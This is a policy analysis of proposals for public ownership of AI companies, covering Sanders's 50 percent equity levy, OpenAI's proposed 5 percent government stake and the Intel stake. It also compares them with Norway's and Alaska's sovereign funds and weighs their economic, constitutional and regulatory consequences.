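In their article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted a share large enough to give the public a voice but small enough to limit the loss of private investment, and they did not envision a controlling stake. Sanders told Roll Call that he wanted the public to be able to "stand up and say no". Half the votes would be enough to block a merger or a charter change, but blocking the release of a dangerous model would depend on getting the board to vote on it beforehand.

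### The payout

The official summary estimates the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion. Five percent of the fund is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. The estimate uses share prices from before the levy. If investors valued the companies 20 percent lower with the government on their boards, the payment would fall to about $820.

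The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, after the fund's costs. Congress would have to pass further legislation to release the money, so the bill does not guarantee anyone a direct payment. The money could also go to health care, education, housing and the environment.

Finding the cash would be harder. Under the bill, no distribution may "require" the fund to sell shares. Roll Call and Axios read this as a ban on sales, though it could also mean sales are optional. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but conceded that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

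Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggest that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence, but that would be true only for a short time. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to below 39 percent after five years and below 30 percent after ten. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that a fund relying on sales could eventually have no shares left to produce revenue.

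The fund might instead borrow against its shares, as *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed. Borrowing $350 billion a year at 4 percent interest would leave it owing $4.2 trillion after ten years. That debt would be manageable if AI shares doubled in value but ruinous if they halved. According to the summary, the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but citizens who had come to rely on the payments would still lose income.

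### The case for taking shares

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. Courts have occasionally used shares to compensate people whose data a company took. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23 percent stake in Clearview AI to people whose faces were in its facial-recognition database.

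In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin replies that almost everything people make relies on earlier knowledge, so Sanders's argument would justify confiscating nearly anything. He thinks writers whose work a company used illegally should sue for damages. This is a fair criticism of the bill as compensation, because it would pay a novelist whose books trained a model the same as someone who wrote nothing. Lawsuits, though, offer nothing to people whose conversations helped train a model but who hold no valuable copyright.

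The more practical argument concerns taxes. The federal government depends heavily on taxes on wages, so if AI replaces many workers, federal revenue could fall just as more people need help. A profits tax might not fill the gap for years, because technology companies often report losses while they grow. Shares gain value as soon as investors expect profits. They also give the Treasury the same interest as other shareholders, which makes it harder for a company to appear profitable to investors but not to the tax authorities. The economist Dean Baker has long proposed replacing the corporate income tax with government-owned shares, partly for this reason.

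Diluting shareholders also hurts people with retirement accounts, as Axios points out. But share ownership is very unequal, and about four in ten American adults own no shares. Someone with $50,000 in a retirement fund, 30 percent of it in the taxed businesses, would lose $7,500 and recover it in seven and a half years if the annual $1,000 payments arrived. Someone with $5 million invested the same way would lose $750,000 and get the same payments.

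Polcz and Bearer-Friend write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have expressed interest in some kind of public stake. But neither supports a compulsory 50 percent levy, and no other senator had sponsored Sanders's bill by August. No published poll seems to cover the bill's actual terms, so it is hard to know how many voters would support them.

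### Objections on investment and political control

The bill could greatly reduce investment, though R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* overstates the harm when it argues that the bill would end American leadership in technology. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a start-up that has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $4 billion and is otherwise worthless. The bill would cut the stake's expected value from $20 million to $10 million, which is no more than it cost, and few people would take that risk. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* adds that investors may pull out in advance if they expect a government that has taken shares once to do so again.

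Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their proposal would reduce investment and delay some development, but they think AI is profitable enough to withstand this. They also point to DeepSeek's success in China, where the state has a larger role in business. For Sanders, some delay is an advantage. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says Americans must be able to "slow it down". But the levy would be a clumsy way to do this, because it would discourage a company making safer warehouse robots as much as one training a dangerous model.

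The fund could also miss the profits it is meant to capture. Windfall Trust notes that AI's gains may go to suppliers, businesses that use AI, or consumers. The bill covers suppliers of chips and data centres, which reduces this risk, but a bank that used AI to halve its costs would owe nothing.

Political control worries critics on both the right and the left. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees the bill as a consequence of the stakes that the Trump administration has taken in other companies. Its analyst Tad DeHaven says in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the government could not be a neutral regulator because it also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Under the bill, politicians would notice if a safety law made AI companies 10 percent less valuable, because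 it would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce each citizen's payment by about $100 a year.

Windfall Trust fears that a government that owns shares in established companies might protect them from newcomers. The bill limits this danger somewhat, because the fund would receive half of any newcomer that grew large enough to threaten them. But the fund would still lose if a foreign company or an open-weight model took their customers.

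Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, supports public control but doubts that ordinary shares are the best way to get it. He prefers a golden share, which would give the government a veto, or regulating AI companies like public utilities. Neither would take half of each company's value. He also warns that if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government, as part-owner, for failing to prevent it.

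### Whether the levy is a tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, but taxes require no compensation. Somin argues that the levy is a taking, whatever Sanders calls it, because the government would seize specific property and one of the levy's main aims is control. Otherwise, he writes, the government could take over your house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

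Supporters rely on *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law on oyster shells. The law required oyster packers to give the state 10 percent of their empty shells, or the equivalent in money if the state preferred, so that it could rebuild the oyster beds. The Court reasoned that Maryland could have demanded the same value in cash, so taking shells made no real difference to the packers.

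This precedent is weaker than it looks. The shells were cheap, the state took only a tenth of them, and it used them to help the packers' own trade. The Court also narrowed the case in 2015 by ruling that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it made them hand over. It distinguished the oysters because they were wild animals that had belonged to the state before anyone caught them. Sanders calls AI a public resource, but the state has never owned the AI companies.

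In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz identify fungibility as the largest obstacle. Courts are more likely to see a tax when the government takes something interchangeable, such as money, and a taking when it demands a particular asset. Publicly traded shares are close to cash, though no court has tested this point. Shares in an unlisted company are less like cash, and half the votes in a company are worth more than their cash price to anyone who wants control. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares makes the old ones less valuable but does not confiscate them.

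Another risk is the rule that Congress must divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. If the levy counted as a direct tax, West Virginia, which has about 0.5 percent of Americans and no large AI company, would have to supply about $36 billion of a $7 trillion total. The bill tries to avoid this by describing the levy as an excise, a tax on an activity, which does not have to be divided by population. But it bases the amount on the company's shares, not its activity, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that their tax resembles a property tax in economic effect.

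Congress could reduce the takings problem by setting the levy in dollars and letting companies pay in shares. Companies with enough cash or credit might then pay in money and keep all the votes, which would defeat Sanders's plan for public control.

### The president's power over the commissioners

The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in Trump v. Slaughter. President Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter over policy differences. The Court held, six to three, that the president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power. It overruled a 1935 decision that had protected independent commissions.

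According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted writing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing on the government's behalf as executive power, but did not define the outer limits of that power. Sanders's commission would own and vote shares, as a pension fund does, and would do none of those three things. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes the Court's remark that some offices may carry no executive power, and the National Law Review quotes the Court as leaving room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

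That argument would probably fail here. Pension funds buy their shares, whereas this commission would get them by law and have to use them to change how private companies treat workers, the public and the environment. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, which reasonably describes the commission's job.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision the same day. But the Court based that exception on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new commission would lack.

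Without protection from removal, the commissioners would have to worry about displeasing the president when they voted. A president could demand that AI companies drop a safety rule, favour a political ally or refuse a customer, and dismiss commissioners who disagreed. Somin had already asked Sanders's supporters whether they wanted someone like Trump to control the industry, and the ruling strengthens that objection. A president would still need the Senate to confirm replacements from the congressional leaders' lists, and so could paralyse the commission more easily than fill it with loyalists.

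The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. A quorum of five would stop a president from dismissing the dissenters and carrying on with the rest. Both rules would make it harder for the commission to act quickly on a dangerous model. Giving the fund non-voting shares would leave the president no votes to direct, but would also remove the veto Sanders wants the public to have.

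## OpenAI's public wealth fund and a 5 percent government stake

In early June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders, who had just announced his plan for the public to own half of each large AI company. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support 50 percent. Sanders insisted on half so that the public would have decision-making power. A month later, news emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent. A voluntary gift would avoid the constitutional dispute over taking shares by force, but the government would still become part-owner of a company it regulates.

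### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 in a paper of policy ideas. It called the ideas "early and exploratory" on the accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the economic gains might otherwise go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Sanders cited the proposal in support of his own bill.

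OpenAI did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from, and a critic in Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague. Altman has been more specific elsewhere. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes his idea of taxing companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund never sold any, its share of each company after *n* years would be:

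1 − 0.975ⁿ

Altman's tax would have taken a total of more than 5 percent by the end of the third year and more than 50 percent by the end of the 28th. It would eventually take as much as Sanders's levy, but investors would have a generation to adjust.

Anthropic raised the idea earlier but more cautiously. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists sovereign wealth funds with AI holdings among nine groups of policies worth studying, and reserves such funds for a future of dramatic job losses. The company said these policies were not necessarily its own positions. In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) still named the funds only as an option if unemployment exceeds historical peaks. For the present, it preferred individual investment accounts, whose holders could own shares in AI companies without the government becoming a shareholder.

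An earlier version of the voluntary approach is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In an illustrative schedule, the company would give away:

- nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output
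- 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output
- 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent
- 50 percent of anything above that

With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion in a year would owe $800 million, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion. Such a promise costs little to sign, because few companies expect to earn that much. Unlike the American funds, the promise was meant to benefit people everywhere, and it would not give shares to any government. But it would not prevent dominance, because large payments would begin only after a company was extraordinarily profitable.

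### The talks in Washington

Altman first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS, summarised in The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. Trump embraced the idea publicly on 5 June 2026, telling reporters that it "would be a beautiful thing" for Americans to become partners in AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Stakes of 1 to 5 percent were under discussion at the time (Axios' *Trump*).

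The Financial Times reported the 5 percent proposal at the start of July. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the talks calling them "very preliminary" and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

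No agreement appears to have followed. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Issuing new shares to the government would now dilute ordinary investors as well as Anthropic's founders and early backers. OpenAI could still decide on a government stake before selling shares to the public, since by August it was considering a listing in 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

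Anthropic's listing may also have opened a route to citizen ownership that needs no new law. The U.S. Treasury accepts large philanthropic gifts of publicly traded shares for Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that the government launched in July 2026. OpenAI's shares cannot qualify while the company is unlisted, but Anthropic's might. A gift of 5 percent of Anthropic at its first-day value would provide about $1,200 for each of the roughly 73 million Americans under 18. Adults would get nothing, but the government would have no stake to protect.

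### What 5 percent would bring

OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. The table assumes 342 million Americans and a fund that pays out 5 percent of its value each year.

| Holding | Value | Per person, once | Per person, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5 percent of Anthropic, at its first-day value | $87.5 billion | $256 | $13 |
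| Sanders's fund, by his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

The first two columns of figures are alternatives to the last, because a fund that paid everyone $125 at once would have nothing left. OpenAI would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output, for a 5 percent stake to provide $1,000 a person every year. The company has struggled to make a profit, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay even $6.

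The Fulcrum argues that a one-off gift of 5 percent is too small and would provide only temporary relief. It proposes that the government regularly sell ten-year bonds and invest the proceeds for a decade. If the government borrowed $100 at 4 percent and earned 7 percent, with compound interest, it would have $197 after ten years and owe $148. If it earned only 2 percent, it would have $122 and still owe $148. Such a fund could last indefinitely, but taxpayers would bear an investment risk that they would not bear with donated shares.

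The public may want more than Altman is offering. Schena (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund.

A 5 percent stake would also bring little control. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26 percent of the company and legally controls it (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). The new shares would reduce the foundation's holding to 24.7 percent but would not by themselves end its right to appoint the board. The negotiators would have to decide whether the government's shares carried votes. At Anthropic, ordinary shares might carry a smaller proportion of the votes than of the equity, because in August the company was considering giving its founders shares with extra votes.

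### The stake in Intel

The US government already owns part of Intel. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake at $20.47 a share, partly by converting subsidies into shares. The subsidies came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip factories. Intel received funding in exchange for its shares, whereas OpenAI would donate its own. By July 2026 Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios, though chip companies in general had done well. The government's stake was worth more than $40 billion by then, about as much as 5 percent of OpenAI.

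The Intel stake carries no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But the deal also gave the government an option to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip-manufacturing business. Some investors had wanted Intel to separate manufacturing from chip design. The option makes that separation more expensive, so in this case public ownership discourages it.

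Intel is one of several such investments. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a federal stake in IBM, and a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations refers to plans for stakes in dozens of companies.

### Regulating a company the government partly owns

During 2026 the federal government gained direct influence over when companies could release AI models. Export controls forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide for most of June. This was the first time the United States had applied such controls to a model instead of hardware. Late that month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. Tom's Hardware points out that news of the 5 percent talks came six days after the delay.

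A government that owned shares in OpenAI would have a financial reason to allow a model's release. If a delay cut the company's value by 2 percent, or about $17 billion, a 5 percent stake would lose about $850 million. That is small next to a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion. The 50 percent stake that Sanders wants would lose $8.5 billion.

A government is more likely to favour one AI company over others if it owns part of only that company. If blocking an Anthropic model shifted $40 billion of value to OpenAI, a government with 5 percent of OpenAI alone would gain $2 billion. With 5 percent of both companies, its gain and loss would cancel out. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would make the government more neutral among them, but the government would still have a reason to protect the whole group from newcomers and open-weight models.

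The government already profits from successful companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But it taxes OpenAI's competitors too, so it gains little when a dollar of profit moves from one American company to another. If it owned a stake in OpenAI, it would gain more when profit moved from a competitor to OpenAI.

Officials may also have political motives that matter more than the money. In August 2026 a judge ordered the Pentagon to rescind its blacklisting of Anthropic, calling it illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the administration (The Information's *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). A company that needs the same government's contracts and approvals might find it hard to refuse a request for shares, even if the gift is called voluntary. AMD and Nvidia set a precedent when they agreed to give the government 15 percent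 of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences.

A company might also use a gift to gain goodwill. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

The same conflict would affect antitrust enforcement, because a successful case could lower the value of the government's shares. State governments would be freer to act because they would own no shares. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in July.

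Defenders think a well-designed fund can avoid conflicts between regulation and ownership. Ma (2026) argues this in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, and an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, calls independent managers the key issue. Independent managers could keep the officials who review models from also handling the shares, but a president could still worry that a safety rule would shrink voters' dividends.

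Diversification would help more. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 2 percent, a fund with all its money in OpenAI would lose 2 percent, but a fund with 1 percent of its money there would lose 0.02 percent. The fund in OpenAI's April paper, which would invest across the economy, is safer in this respect than a fund that simply keeps the shares AI companies donate.

### Whether a stake limits concentration

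Giving away 5 percent of OpenAI would act as a kind of insurance, making citizens somewhat richer in a world dominated by the company. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, each American's part of the stake would rise from $125 to $1,250. The gift would not give citizens more control over OpenAI or change its share of any market, the data centres it rents or the terms it offers to companies that build on its models.

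The stake could also strengthen the companies that give it. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) shares Windfall Trust's fear that a fund might shield AI companies from competition, and thinks it might also shield them from regulation. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) predicts that managers of a public fund would support Nvidia's chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. A 5 percent stake would create much weaker incentives of this kind than the 50 percent stake in Sanders's bill.

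A government stake could also lower a company's borrowing costs, because lenders might assume that the government would rescue a company it partly owned. An interest rate one percentage point lower on $100 billion of debt would save $1 billion a year, an advantage that a start-up without a government shareholder would not have. Officials could reduce this advantage by ruling out rescues in advance, though lenders might not believe them.

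In return for accepting the shares, the government could ask OpenAI to limit its market power, for example by promising to serve competing applications on equal terms. The Intel deal shows that a share agreement can include conditions on how a company organises its business. But the government would be negotiating those conditions while hoping to profit from its shares. Congress could also impose a neutrality rule on every large developer without the government owning shares in any of them.

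The companies might not get lasting protection from larger demands either. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has argued that OpenAI's offer will look modest beside Sanders's plan and that full nationalisation of the leading AI companies is coming regardless. Even if he is wrong about nationalisation, a gift of 5 percent would not stop a later Congress from demanding more.

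## Norway's and Alaska's public funds

Sam Altman wanted AI companies to give shares to a fund like Alaska's, and supporters of public stakes in AI also cite Norway's much larger fund. Both funds started with cash from oil, which they invest on behalf of residents. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend, while Norway spends its returns through the government budget. Most American proposals for AI would instead start with shares in the AI companies themselves.

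### How Norway manages its fund

The Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the Oil Fund, received its first deposit in 1996. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.35 trillion, or $420,000 for each Norwegian. An American fund with the same amount per person would hold about $140 trillion, far more than the combined value of all listed American companies.

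Three bodies share responsibility for the fund. Parliament passed the law that governs it and endorses the most important choices, such as keeping 70 percent of the money in shares. The finance ministry writes the manager's mandate and chooses a benchmark index, a list of thousands of shares and bonds that the manager has to follow closely. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through its division Norges Bank Investment Management. The bank decides what to buy and how to vote the fund's shares without instructions from the ministry, according to the Norwegian Government's *Executive summary* of its 2026 white paper. But it has little room to depart from the index. About 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the index.

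The state deposits its net cash from oil and gas in the fund and withdraws enough to cover the rest of the budget deficit. A fiscal guideline limits these withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government estimates at 3 percent a year. Three percent of the fund's September value is 660 billion kroner. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The fund has returned 4.5 percent a year since 1998 after inflation and costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*.

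The guideline is a political agreement, not a law, and spending exceeded it in 2020 during the pandemic. But governments of different parties have mostly kept to it, and in 2017 the government lowered it from 4 percent to 3. Even so, the fund was expected to pay for about 27 percent of the 2026 central government budget.

The fund invests only outside Norway. Investing so much money in a small economy would push up wages and the exchange rate and hurt other exporters, a problem known as Dutch disease. The rule also stops the government from using the fund to become the main owner of Norwegian business. A separate fund that invests in Norway and its Nordic neighbours is about one-fiftieth the size.

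The fund may also hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in any one company, except property companies. The cap was once 5 percent, according to the Norwegian Government's *Provisions on the Management of the Government Pension Fund*. As the fund grew, Norges Bank found the cap too tight and asked for 15 percent in *The ownership limit for the Government Pension Fund* (2008). The ministry settled on 10. Few holdings come near the cap. At the end of 2025 the average stake was 1.5 percent, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. The largest, excluding listed property companies, was 9.2 percent, in the British chemicals company Croda.

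### What Norway owns in AI

The fund owns small stakes in most of the large listed companies in the AI supply chain. The figures below, for 30 June 2026, come from BusinessToday's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026).

| Company | Stake | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | $62 billion |
| Apple | 1.24% | $52 billion |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | $50 billion |
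| Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion |
| TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 1.7% | $34 billion |
| SpaceX | 0.05% | $1.2 billion |

The fund's Nvidia stake alone is worth about $11,000 per Norwegian but gives Norway almost no say in what Nvidia does. Technology shares earned the fund 1,065 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, well over half of its total profit, according to the slides in Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). So a country can profit a great deal from AI by investing in a stock index. But the fund misses the early growth of companies like OpenAI, because it can buy unlisted shares only if the company's board has said it intends to list.

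Norway also shares in the risk. In September 2026 Norges Bank warned the ministry that many of the largest companies in the index depend on the same things, including the return on AI infrastructure and access to advanced chips. The bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* describes two scenarios in which AI disappoints investors. The fund loses 18 percent of its value in the 2024 scenario and 35 percent in the 2025 one. A 35 percent fall from the September value would cut the 3 percent allowance from 660 billion kroner to about 430 billion. The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, warns in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* that tax revenue might fall at the same time.

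The bank still advised against capping any company's or sector's share of the index. Since 1994, a lower cap on individual companies would consistently have reduced returns. The bank also noted that if a company split up, a cap might no longer apply to its parts, even though the fund's exposure had not changed. Similarly, if structural separation forced Alphabet to sell its cloud business, the fund would own shares in two companies and be just as dependent on AI as before.

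### Voting and the suspension of exclusions

Norges Bank Investment Management voted on 75,757 resolutions in the first half of 2026 and publishes its votes. It often loses, as in November 2025, when it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion and Tesla's shareholders approved it with more than 75 percent of the vote. At Alphabet and Meta, outside investors can rarely win because founders hold shares with extra votes. Hiru News' *Mighty Norway wealth fund warns of erosion in shareholder rights* reports that the fund's officials see such arrangements as part of a general weakening of independent shareholders.

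The fund could also refuse to own a company. Under guidelines adopted in 2004, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies that made certain products, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, or that acted in seriously unethical ways, such as by contributing to human rights abuses. The council recommended which companies to exclude, and in recent years the bank made the final decision.

In August 2025 the bank excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar and five Israeli banks over their links to the war in Gaza and the occupation of the West Bank. The US State Department objected. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all sold cloud services to the Israeli government, and the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the same guidelines could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's biggest technology companies. On the June 2026 figures, its shares in Microsoft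 and Alphabet were worth $85 billion.

Stoltenberg raised the problem in parliament on 23 October 2025. On 4 November parliament asked for a review, and three days later the ministry introduced temporary guidelines that stopped new exclusions. The Council could still identify problem companies, but only so that the bank could raise the matter with them. ICAN Norge, the Norwegian branch of the campaign against nuclear weapons, complains in *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that the change skipped the usual committee stage. LO, the country's largest trade union confederation, calls the change the most extensive reorganisation of the ethical rules since 2004 in *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*. The bank can still sell shares it considers a financial risk.

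The review committee, chaired by a former central bank governor, reported on 15 October 2026. It wants the bank normally to try to change a company's behaviour first and exclude the company only if that fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The Council would keep assessing companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The committee would also let the fund buy shares in nuclear-weapons makers based in allied nuclear powers. That proposal drew the angriest reaction, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The government still has to consult the public and take the matter to parliament.

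The proposals would make the sudden exclusion of a large technology company less likely, and would give more discretion to a bank whose main duty is to earn the highest possible return. In the proposals' defence, the government's white paper says that the fund is "not a policy tool" for anything except long-term saving, and a fund with purely financial aims is less likely to provoke foreign governments. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* notes that more than half the fund's money is in the United States.

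But Tollersrud (2026), in the commentary *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether Norway can still afford high ethical standards now that its welfare state depends on the fund's returns. The government's response should worry supporters of an AI fund. Norway owns little more than 1 percent of each of these technology companies and does not regulate them in their home country, yet its government suspended its own rules within about two weeks because it faced the prospect of having to sell its shares.

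### How Alaska sets its dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Royalties are payments from companies that extract oil from state land. A later law raised the share to half for newer leases. The fund is now worth more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. The state constitution bars the legislature from spending the principal, but the legislature can spend the investment earnings by a simple majority vote.

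Governor Jay Hammond of Alaska wanted every resident to receive a cheque partly so that voters would guard the fund. This seems to have worked. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83 percent said no.

The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. A formula in state law then set the amount for more than three decades. It starts with realised income, meaning interest, dividends and profits on assets the fund has sold:

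dividend = ½ × 21% × (realised income over five years) / number of recipients

If the fund realises $4 billion a year for five years, the total for dividends is half of 21 percent of $20 billion, or $2.1 billion. If 620,000 people qualify, each gets about $3,390. Using five years of income reduces the effect of sudden market changes on the dividend.

The formula stopped determining the dividend after oil prices collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for dividends, so residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them in August 2017. The state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, so legislators have to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

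A 2018 law limited how much the state may take from Alaska's Permanent Fund each year. The limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. The law did not set how this money is divided between dividends and public services. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so a larger dividend leaves less money for schools and roads unless the state uses its savings.

Alaska residents each received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The amounts followed the state budget more than the fund's performance. The fund lost a little money in the year before the record 2022 payment, but oil prices were high after Russia invaded Ukraine, and legislators added an energy payment. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, adjusted for inflation, and used less than a fifth of what the state withdrew from the fund. The old formula, which is still in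 state law, would have paid roughly $3,800.

The dispute has also affected the fund's management. The governor appoints all six trustees. In December 2021 they dismissed the executive director, Angela Rodell, after a year of record returns. Rodell believed they were retaliating because she had opposed withdrawals above the limit, which Governor Mike Dunleavy had sought in order to pay larger dividends. An investigation for the legislature found no proof that Dunleavy had ordered the dismissal.

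### What the dividend did to work and poverty

A payment to everyone might lead some people to work less. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in a 2022 study. No other state introduced such a dividend, so they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that closely matched Alaska's employment before 1982. They compared the real Alaska with the synthetic one through 2014, and repeated the comparison for other states to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

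The share of Alaskans with jobs differed from the synthetic figure by about 0.1 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents' spending created jobs for others. They support this with their finding that employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, than in industries that sell elsewhere.

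The study is good evidence that a modest dividend does not cause people to leave work in large numbers, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a national AI dividend. It had only five years of data for matching the states, and Alaska was in an oil boom in the early 1980s. The dividend money also came largely from oil sales and investments outside the state, so it added to local demand. An American AI dividend would mostly move money from some Americans to others. That could still increase spending if the recipients were poorer than the shareholders, but probably by less. Nobody can live on $1,000 or $2,000 a year, so the Alaskan results cannot show how people would respond to payments large enough to replace wages lost to AI.

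Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year out of poverty. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that police recorded 10 percent more substance-abuse incidents in the four weeks after payment, but 8 percent fewer property crimes.

### Oil money and AI shares

Unlike AI, an oil field cannot move. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent, and companies keep drilling there because the oil is there. The state also shares the companies' costs. Since 2022, most of the tax has been based on cash flow, so the state refunds a share of each investment when the company makes it and takes the same share of the proceeds.

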